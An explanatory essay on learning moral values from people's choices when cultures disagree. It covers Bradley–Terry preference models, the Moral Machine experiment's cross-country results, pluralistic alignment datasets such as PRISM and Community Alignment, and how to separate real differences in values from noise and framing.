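# Learning moral values from the choices of people whose cultures disagree

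## What it means to learn values from choices, and what would count as success

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what people value from the choices they make. A researcher shows people pairs of options, records which one each person picks, and fits a mathematical function that reproduces the picks as closely as possible. The function can then score options that nobody has compared. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists some decisions researchers have applied these methods to: whom an automated vehicle should spare, who should receive a kidney, how to divide food among food banks, and how a language model should respond to a prompt.

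For language models, this kind of learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a developer uses their picks to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly.

Learning values from choices is simplest when people want the same thing, but on moral questions they often do not. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) that some societies put great weight on respect for the elderly and others on protecting the young. A machine that learns from both will receive opposite answers to the same question. Whether it can still learn one consistent set of values depends partly on how the method turns choices into numbers.

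### From a choice to a number

Kim and colleagues use data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dilemma offers two outcomes. To make outcomes comparable, the researchers describe each one by a set of counts, called features: how many of the people spared are old, how many are female, how many are doctors, and how many were crossing on a red light. They assume that every respondent gives each feature a weight, a number for how much it adds to the value of an outcome. The value of an outcome is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by its weight. This rule is called a linear value function.

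A linear model assumes that a second child adds exactly as much value as the first, and that the weight on a child stays the same whoever else is in the road. Kim and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity. It also means that a judgement about a female doctor helps to estimate the weights that apply to other women and other doctors, because she shares features with them.

In an example with invented numbers, a respondent gives each person spared a weight of 1.0, adds 0.8 if that person is a child, and subtracts 0.3 if that person is a passenger in the car. The car can swerve and spare one child who is crossing the road, or keep going and spare its two adult passengers. Sparing the child has a value of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, and sparing the passengers has a value of 2 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 1.4, a difference of 0.4 in favour of the child.

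A person who followed these values mechanically would spare the child every time. Real choices are less regular, so researchers usually add a step that turns the difference in value into a probability. The most common version is the Bradley–Terry model. If d stands for the value of option A minus the value of option B, then

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is the constant 2.718. A difference of 0 gives 50%. The invented difference of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. However large the difference becomes, the probability never quite reaches 100%.

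The formula uses only the difference, so adding ten points to both outcomes changes nothing. Doubling every weight keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same but raises the difference from 0.4 to 0.8 and the probability from 60% to 69%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how reliably a person chooses, not necessarily how strongly they feel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy that comes from comparisons and cannot serve as an absolute measure.

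In practice a researcher sees the choices and has to find the weights. The researcher starts with trial weights, computes the probability that the formula gives to each recorded choice, and adjusts the weights until the recorded choices are, taken together, as probable as possible. The usual penalty for a single choice is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the invented case the penalty is 0.51 if the respondent spares the child and 0.91 if the respondent spares the passengers, so a record full of spared passengers would shift the weights toward sparing the passengers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same penalty as the standard one for training reward models. There the outcomes are answers to a prompt, and a large network usually replaces the short list of weights.

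Some evidence suggests that the probabilities reflect how people actually decide. Kim and colleagues estimated weights for 1,727 respondents in the United States, who had made 22,451 judgements, and compared the resulting probabilities with the time each judgement took. Respondents took longer when the estimated probability was close to 50%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of indifference between the two outcomes.

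Flanigan and Si give two reasons why a recorded choice is weaker evidence of a person's values than it looks. First, people hesitate for different reasons. A person may hesitate between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag because nothing is at stake, and between a thousand strangers and their own mother because two strong commitments collide. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a near-zero difference between the options and treats the eventual choice as a noisy pick between near-equals. Second, some concerns cannot be captured by any single dilemma. Somebody who wants a car's rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately cannot say whom to spare in one case without knowing what the car does in all the others. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forcing undecided people to answer damaged the learned values badly on some measures and only modestly on others, while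 letting people report indecision could greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Simulations cannot show how often real respondents are torn in this way.

### What makes a value function coherent

A value function is coherent if it ranks outcomes without cycles, such as placing A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who has these cyclic preferences and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. Starting with stamp A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the process. The argument assumes that she always finds each swap worth some money, whatever she has already paid, and not all philosophers accept this. For a machine, the simpler problem is that a cycle gives no guidance on which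 of the three options to choose.

Numbers cannot form a cycle, because if the value of A exceeds that of B, and the value of B exceeds that of C, then the value of A exceeds that of C. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, states the theorem that numbers can represent a ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is a complete preference relation, which means that it compares every pair of options and is transitive. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.

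Any procedure that assigns one number to each outcome produces coherent values, whatever choices it learns from. A function that gives every outcome a value of five is coherent but useless. Researchers therefore also want fit, meaning how well the function reproduces the choices of each group that supplied them. Coherence and fit can conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that even when every individual is consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single value function for that population must contradict at least one of these majorities.

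### Disagreement as noise

Standard training does not distinguish between groups of people. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), it assumes that everyone's answers follow one unknown value function, and it uses the Bradley–Terry probabilities to allow for noise and inconsistency in those answers. The calculation never includes who made each choice. The paper calls such missing information "hidden context" and gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The customers who need the information give accurate feedback, but they are outnumbered, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

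Halpern and colleagues write that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this discards information, because variation between people is a signal about what they value.

The assumption yields a simple penalty to minimise, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. It persists in current research. To test its method, *ABC-Align* (2026) generates artificial preference data from a single true reward function and adds random noise to represent disagreement among annotators, so all the annotators in that experiment have the same values.

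Agreement rates alone cannot show whether the assumption holds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one of the papers that established RLHF for language models, reports that its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two very different populations would produce this figure. In one, all labelers share the same view of the better answer and pick it 84% of the time, choosing the other by mistake the rest of the time. In the other, nobody makes mistakes, but on each question 84% of labelers prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. A model trained without data on who made each choice cannot distinguish these populations. It will fit a single function even to the second, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this function ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count.

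### Two invented communities

In an invented example, a car with failed brakes can spare a child, an older person or an adult passenger who is neither young nor old. The population consists of two communities, and everyone within a community ranks the three the same way.

| Invented community | Share of population | Spare first | Spare second | Spare third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 55% | Child | Older person | Passenger |
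| Community B | 45% | Older person | Passenger | Child |

Each community's ranking is coherent on its own, and a value function with three weights can represent either one exactly. Both communities rank the older person above the passenger, but they disagree about where to rank the child.

### What it could mean to absorb both rankings

A system might learn the judgements of both communities in the sense that it can predict them. It would predict that a member of Community A spares the child over the older person and that a member of Community B does the opposite. Researchers can test this by holding back some of the recorded choices and counting how many the system gets right. Sorensen and colleagues define a related standard for whole populations, distributional pluralism, under which a model gives each answer as often as the population does. This standard doesn't require the system to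 tell the groups apart. A system could meet it by answering "the child" 55% of the time when the alternative is the older person, with no record of which community prefers which answer.

A more ambitious aim is to keep both sets of values intact and usable. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this for individuals. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each annotator their own weights on them, so it can estimate a new annotator's values from only a few comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues describe two uses for a system that can represent several perspectives. It can be steerable, answering faithfully from whichever perspective a user specifies, or it can present the whole range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of opinions a public finds acceptable.

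Good predictions do not prove that a system holds the right values in this way, because two sets of weights can give the same answers on every case in a test and different answers on the next one. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely language models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, the models' outputs were similarly accurate even though their processes differed greatly in how well they matched the policy.

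A system that has to act, not just predict, needs a single value function. A self-driving car cannot respond to a child in the road with a range of reasonable answers, and members of both communities have to live with what it does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap between prediction and action. Their model estimates the values of individuals and groups, but they leave out how to combine those values into a decision.

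More accurate prediction would not close the gap. Suppose two friends rate two restaurants out of ten. The first restaurant gets a 10 and a 2, and the second gets two 5s. Adding up the ratings favours the first restaurant, by 12 to 10. The Least Misery rule, which compares only the lowest rating each option receives, favours the second, by 5 to 2. Both friends' preferences are known, but the choice of restaurant still depends on the rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) uses disagreements between these two rules to show that ratings alone do not determine what a group should do. It treats who may pick the rule as a separate question from whether a model applies the rule correctly.

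Accurate predictions of people's choices don't by themselves determine what a car should do. The car could do whatever most people would choose, or draw at random in proportion to their views, but each policy is a rule for combining people's values that somebody has to add to the predictions and defend. Random choice has a further drawback in a car, since Sorensen and colleagues warn against it where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

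*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values conflict and no common scale exists for them, a system that must act can only apply an unjustified weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or hand each decision back to people, which is impractical at scale. Utilitarians would reject the premise that there is no common scale, because they put everybody's interests on one. They still have to say how, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often disagree about how to make such reductions. It describes five common ways of handling conflicting preferences and finds no simple solution that is plausible in every application.

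Success therefore requires different evidence in each case. If the goal is prediction, accurate forecasts for each community are enough. If the goal is to keep both rankings side by side, the learned weights must continue to match each community's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. A value function for the car will be coherent by construction, so we still have to ask how far it departs from each community's ranking and what justifies the rule that produced it.

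## Collecting the choices and measuring where countries differ

Communities A and B disagree completely about where a child ranks. To find out whether real populations disagree that sharply, researchers need choices from many places about comparable dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built a website, the Moral Machine, to collect them and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018). Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

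### How the Moral Machine asks

Each visitor sees drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group, and if it swerves, it kills another. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20 characters, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and cannot express indifference.

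In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor who spares the passengers may care about their age, their place in the car or the red light, and this one choice cannot show which. The site therefore varies these features at random. Over many dilemmas, younger groups are inside the car about as often as older groups, so researchers can estimate the effect of age separately from the effect of being a passenger.

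A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six factors, two dilemmas per factor: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. The remaining dilemma is an entirely random mix. The site also randomises three other factors: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

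In the age dilemmas, the site matches the two sides by number and gender, so a girl on one side is paired with a woman or an elderly woman on the other. Dilemmas between adults and elderly people also count, so "young" in the results means "younger".

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. The researchers inferred each visitor's country from their device's IP address, which shows where the person was at the time but does not directly measure the culture they grew up in.

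### Reading an average marginal component effect

The researchers summarise each factor with an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of being spared that comes with one feature, averaged over all the others. For age, it is

AMCE = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

Awad and colleagues compute it by turning each dilemma into two rows of data, one for each group. They mark a row 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 if not, then run a linear regression of the marks on the feature. Some traffic-signal conditions came up more often than others by design, so they reweight the rows to correct for this. They also widen the margins of error because choices by the same person tend to resemble each other.

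Suppose, with invented numbers, that respondents face 1,000 age dilemmas and spare the younger group in 700 of them. The shares are 0.70 and 0.30, and the AMCE is their difference, 0.40. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the two shares always add up to one and can be calculated from the AMCE. The real worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

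An AMCE averages over respondents and over the other features, so it is not a weight in a value function. If everybody had the same values and the two groups differed only in age, a 75% chance of sparing the younger group would correspond to a difference in value of about 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model, but neither condition holds in the real data.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. The site later added dilemmas between similar groups, such as two groups of elderly people. Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results, and they estimate that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, even though nobody's values would have changed. The nine effects can be compared with each other because they come from one design, but a designer could not program a car to use 0.49 as the value of youth.

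The method assumes that a respondent's answer does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it or on which side of the screen an outcome appears. The researchers checked both assumptions by estimating the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session and for each side of the screen, and the estimates hardly changed. The effects were somewhat larger among respondents who opened the written description of a dilemma than among those who relied on the pictures, so the published estimates may be slightly too low.

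### The worldwide averages

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and younger characters over older ones. Respondents also favoured, less strongly, people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people and women. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, or roughly 53% against 47%.

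The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats. These results describe opinion but don't settle policy, and a German ethics commission had already rejected any distinction by age in 2017.

The worldwide averages also give more weight to countries with many visitors to the site, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Awad and colleagues consider two alternatives. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as a large country, while weighting by population would let China and India dominate. They call all three options justifiable and open to criticism, so any single worldwide figure depends on a judgment about how much each country's choices should count.

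### Three groups of countries

The researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted each AMCE into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. A clustering algorithm then started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar groups until all the countries formed a single tree. The tree has three large branches near the top.

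| Cluster | Typical members | Preferences that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | A stronger preference for letting the car stay on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | A much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French ties | A stronger preference for the young, for people of higher status, for women and for the fit; a weaker one for humans over pets |

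The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people who cross legally hardly vary between the clusters. Individual countries still differ on legal crossing, and respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers. A Moral Machine website lets readers compare any two countries with each other and with the world average.

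Language does not seem to explain the clusters, because nearly the same ones appeared when the researchers used only the answers of people who had looked at the pictures without opening the text. The clusters also partly match known cultural regions. The researchers divided the tree into nine groups and paired each with one of the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values. They found that 54% of the countries fell into the region paired with their group, far more than with random groupings.

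### Does any country reverse the preference for the young?

The charts of the three clusters show z-scores, which are easy to misread. A negative score for the Eastern cluster means that its preference for sparing the young is weaker than the average country's, not that respondents there would rather spare older people.

Awad and colleagues plot the unstandardised effects for all 130 countries, and the age effects run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Respondents therefore spare the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the country, and no country in the analysis reverses the preference for the young. Reversals are more likely where the average preference is weak. For gender, the researchers report a preference for female characters in "nearly all countries", so there may be a few exceptions.

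Differences in the strength of a preference are easier to reconcile than differences in its direction, but they still cause conflict. Suppose each person spared has a weight of 1.0 in two invented countries, and a child adds 1.4 in Country X and 0.4 in Country Y.

| Invented dilemma | Country X | Country Y | Compromise (a child adds 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child or one older person | 2.4 against 1.0: child | 1.4 against 1.0: child | 1.9 against 1.0: child |
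| One child or two older people | 2.4 against 2.0: child | 1.4 against 2.0: older people | 1.9 against 2.0: older people |

Both countries prefer the child in a choice between one child and one older person, so any compromise between their weights will too. They disagree when the choice is between a child and a larger number of older people, and any compromise then has to contradict one of them. Communities A and B disagree even about one child and one older person, so no weight on a child can satisfy both.

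The invented communities therefore disagree more deeply about age than any two countries in the Moral Machine data. The milder disagreement between countries makes it easier to find one rule for many of them, but only to a limited extent. A real car may well have to choose between groups of different sizes, and in those cases a difference in how strongly countries hold a preference is enough to produce opposite answers.

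### What goes together with the differences

Awad and colleagues compared the strength of each country's preferences with measures of its culture and economy. One measure was individualism, the degree to which a culture stresses the individual over the group. Across 87 countries, individualism correlated with the preference for sparing the young (0.43) and the preference for sparing more characters (0.50). The researchers connect the first result to the respect that collectivist cultures give to older members of the community.

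Part of this may be due to how carefully people answered. Individualism also goes with a stronger preference for humans over pets (0.47). If respondents in some countries answered more carefully, every effect there would be larger, even if their values were the same as everyone else's. But careless answers cannot account for everything. In countries with a stronger rule of law, respondents show a stronger preference for humans and for larger groups but a weaker one for people of higher status. Differences in care alone would move all three preferences in the same direction.

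The researchers also measured how much each country's nine effects differ from those of the United States. Across 72 countries, this difference has a correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance from the United States, as estimated from the long-running World Values Survey. The association remains when the researchers control for geographical distance, but cultural and geographical distance together account for only 18% of the variation in this difference among the 65 countries in that analysis.

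Awad and colleagues see these correlations as a sign that the data are meaningful, even though visitors were self-selected and mostly young, male and college-educated. The correlations show that the differences between countries are not random, but they do not identify a cause, and the researchers do not claim one.

Personal characteristics explained even less. Among the 492,921 people who completed the survey, the researchers compared younger with older respondents, men with women, and people at opposite ends of the scales for education, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

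That finding is about the averages of large groups, and individuals inside a group can still hold opposite values. In the age results, even in the country with the strongest preference for the young, about one choice in five went to the older group. The gap between the countries with the strongest and weakest preferences is only about ten percentage points. So there could be more disagreement inside each country than between the averages of any two, and a dataset that records only countries would miss it.

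### What a dataset has to record

Totals alone cannot show whether the choices for older groups came from a minority who always favour older people or from people who usually favour the young. Two choices from each person can begin to separate these possibilities, and the Moral Machine happens to ask about age twice in a session. In an invented example, two extreme populations each give 75% of their choices to the younger group.

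| Answers to two age dilemmas | Everyone favours the young 75% of the time | 75% always favour the young, 25% always the old |
|---|---|---|
| Younger group both times | 56% | 75% |
| One of each | 38% | 0% |
| Older group both times | 6% | 25% |

Real answers would be harder to interpret because the two dilemmas also differ in other features. More choices from each person make the pattern clearer. The American data that Kim and colleagues used have 13 judgements per person, which is one full session.

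To study disagreement, researchers need an identifier, which can be anonymous, that links each person's choices. To compare groups, they also need to know where each person lives and something about who they are. If a dataset leaves these out, researchers cannot recover them from the choices alone.

It also helps if several people answer the same question. The Moral Machine has only about 8,300 possible age dilemmas, and visitors made about 6 million decisions on them, or several hundred per dilemma on average. Dilemmas about the number of characters come in far more versions and rarely repeat, but the designers built every dilemma from known features, so a judgement about a girl in one dilemma is evidence about how people judge girls in others. Answers from a language model have no agreed list of features, so if two people judge different answers to different prompts, it is hard to tell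 whether they disagree.

### Two datasets of language-model answers

Two newer datasets apply these lessons to language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. The dataset deliberately emphasizes controversial and value-laden subjects, where people were expected to disagree. It links every rating to a detailed profile of the participant, including their background and stated preferences. Its British and American samples match the census.

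The profiles make PRISM well suited to studying individuals, but it is much less suited to studying countries. If its 1,500 participants were spread evenly, each country would have 20, far fewer than the 100 that Awad and colleagues required before calculating a country's effects.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness, in the answers that people get to choose from. Suppose users tell a chatbot about a loss. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, both groups have to pick a secular reply, and the record will not show their disagreement.

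To see how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers expressed opposite values on one of the two dimensions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Individuals within each of the five countries again varied widely on both dimensions.

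The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Answers in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. Another language model classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain. When a model answered a prompt four times independently, at least one answer was traditional in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one reflected survival values in 30%. Raising the randomness of the models' word choice did not reliably make the answers more varied.

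PRISM's answers are too alike even though they came from 21 different models, and greater diversity among participants cannot make up for this. Zhang and colleagues tried four common methods of adapting a model to people's preferences, and all of them struggled to learn either dimension from PRISM's answers.

Their remedy is to ask one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. All four methods then learned the preferences better, and answers from this one model worked better than independent answers from 21 models. However, many sets still lacked one side of the disagreement, and a request for diverse values may miss values that rarely appear in the model's answers.

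Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

| | Moral Machine | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two outcomes of a car crash | Answers in live conversations with 21 models | Answers written to differ in values |
| Who chose | Known for those who took an optional survey | Detailed profile of each participant | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
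| Where | 233 countries and territories | 75 countries | 5 countries |
| From each person | 13 dilemmas a session | About 5 conversations on average | Many conversations |
| Same question to several people | Often for age, gender and fitness; rarely for the number of characters | Conversations differ from person to person | At least 10 people for each of 2,582 sets of answers |

In Community Alignment, 44% of the judgements include a written explanation. Explanations can reveal differences that the choices alone don't show, such as when two people choose the same answer for incompatible reasons. But Community Alignment covers a narrow range of countries, with none of the Confucian or majority-Muslim countries that make up most of the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, where the preference for the young was weakest.

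## Telling a difference in values from noise, framing and circumstance

Respondents in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster spared younger characters less often than respondents in the Southern cluster. This doesn't by itself show that Eastern respondents value youth less, because two groups with identical values can still choose differently. The question may leave out the answer that many people in one group would have given. The website may attract unusual people in one country and typical people in another. One group may choose by mistake more often, or the model may fail to capture a pattern that both groups share. The groups may also hold different beliefs about the world. Researchers can check for each of these, though checking for different beliefs depends on assumptions that they can't get from data, however much they collect.

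### A question with no option for equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine have no way to say that a car should ignore age. To find out how many people hold that view, Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two versions of a survey (*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, 2020). Both versions asked how self-driving cars should be programmed to treat people who differ in one feature, such as age. In the first version, respondents could only choose which group the car should save and which it should kill. In the second, they could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

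The first version closely reproduced the Moral Machine's worldwide results. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7% of respondents saved the women. In the second version, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of people.

The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which could have made the third more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore asked another 843 Americans, describing the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still chose the third option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the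 road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people on each side. The other's also depended on personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's designers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, object that the wording still matters. They argue that fewer people would pick the third option if a survey described it, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray's rewording had already reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues add that visitors to the Moral Machine could ignore age by deciding each dilemma on some other difference, such as who was crossing legally. If millions of people had done that, the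 effect of age would have been close to zero.

The reply also presents new data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint of a slider stood for equal treatment. It was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving, and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, but not for age, number, species or legal crossing. Visitors' choices in the dilemmas had also shown only weak preferences on the first four. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

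Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, and some visitors may have left it near that point, so the sliders are not fully independent evidence. Age therefore remains disputed: most people ask for equal treatment in one format and favour the young in the other. On gender and status, both formats suggest that many people want a car to ignore differences that influence their own forced choices. Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but it would not follow that people want racist cars.

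In later work, Paulo and Bigman point out that even "equal treatment" is ambiguous, and they propose the concept of impartiality instead. For example, a car that ignores age could save the larger group every time, or it could draw lots to give both groups the same chance.

A missing option can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose, in an invented country, that a share s of the people always spare the younger group, and that everyone else wants age ignored and therefore spares the younger group half the time. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age is then

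AMCE = [s + (1 − s)/2] − (1 − s)/2 = s

So two countries with AMCEs of 0.6 and 0.4, roughly the extremes in the real data, could agree completely about which age group to favour if age counts, and differ only in how many people think it should count. That is still a moral disagreement, but a compromise between two weights on youth would misrepresent it. Researchers could detect it by offering a neutrally worded third option to a random half of the respondents in each country. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries and acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures.

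### Who chose to answer

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and only about 27% of those who gave their demographic details were women. Researchers usually correct for this kind of imbalance by reweighting the data, so that each woman's answers count for more and the sample matches the population.

Reweighting by the characteristics in the survey probably changes little. Awad and colleagues found that none of the six characteristics they recorded changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. For example, men's preference for sparing women was about 0.06 weaker than women's, so raising the share of women from 27% to 50% would strengthen the overall preference by only about 0.014. By comparison, countries' age effects differ by up to 0.2. The researchers also reweighted their data themselves and count that analysis among the signs that the data are reliable.

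Weights can correct only for measured characteristics. A person who seeks out a website about fatal crashes may think differently from a neighbour of the same age, gender and education. This difference may also vary between countries, for instance if internet users are a small elite in one and nearly everybody in another. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer.

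A better check is to put the same questions to people recruited to match the population. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey came close to doing this in the United States and the United Kingdom, and its results resembled the Moral Machine's, although its panel members were also volunteers. Self-selection is therefore less likely to explain the main worldwide preferences. The survey provides little evidence about differences between clusters, because both countries are Western.

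Small samples are a simpler problem, and the country comparison includes places with barely more than 100 respondents. If 100 people answer two age dilemmas each and spare the younger group 75% of the time, the AMCE is 0.50, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Chance alone could produce a large part of the gap between two small countries. For the country with the most respondents, about 448,000, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.002. Researchers can check for chance by randomly splitting each country's respondents into two halves and calculating the effects for each half. If the halves of one country differ as much as two countries do, the difference between the countries is not evidence that their values differ.

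### The same person on another day

People also change their own answers to the same moral question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

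One of the difficult pairs in the larger of their two studies looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Overall, 63% of the answers favoured Patient A. On this pair and two other controversial ones, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, they did so at most 1% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. The researchers also cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgement on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Those dilemmas are closer to the Moral Machine's.

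Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. The changes were more common when a participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues note that these participants may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case their values have not changed.

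The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people differ from each other than from themselves, because the single-session models contain more error. A single session has too few answers to recover a person's rule exactly, so even an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly produced models that agreed only 89% of the time. The samples were small and mostly American.

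Some of the changes may be real changes of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the experiment and analyses 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Purely random slips would not produce that trend, because they are as likely after one day as after ten. Some participants appeared to simplify their decisions over time by considering fewer features, while others varied without a clear direction.

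If a person's answers to a repeated question vary at random, averaging them gets closer to the person's values. But if the person has reconsidered, averaging mixes an old view with a new one, and someone has to decide which a machine should learn. Repeating the question both within a session and weeks later helps to tell random slips from changes of mind. Slips should be about equally common over both gaps, whereas changes of mind should appear mainly over the longer one.

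Slips affect group comparisons in a predictable way. Suppose that people pick the option they did not intend with probability e, whatever the dilemma. Then

measured AMCE = (1 − 2e) × AMCE without slips

Suppose two invented countries would both have an AMCE for age of 0.60 if nobody slipped. If people slip 5% of the time in the first and 15% in the second, the measured AMCEs are 0.54 and 0.42. Researchers could estimate the slip rate, e, by asking each question twice, because a person's two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is about 10% in the first country and 26% in the second. They could then divide each measured effect by 1 − 2e and recover 0.60 for both. In practice slips are more common in close cases, so a single rate is only an approximation. The Moral Machine almost never shows a visitor the same dilemma twice, so researchers cannot use its data to estimate even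 this approximate rate.

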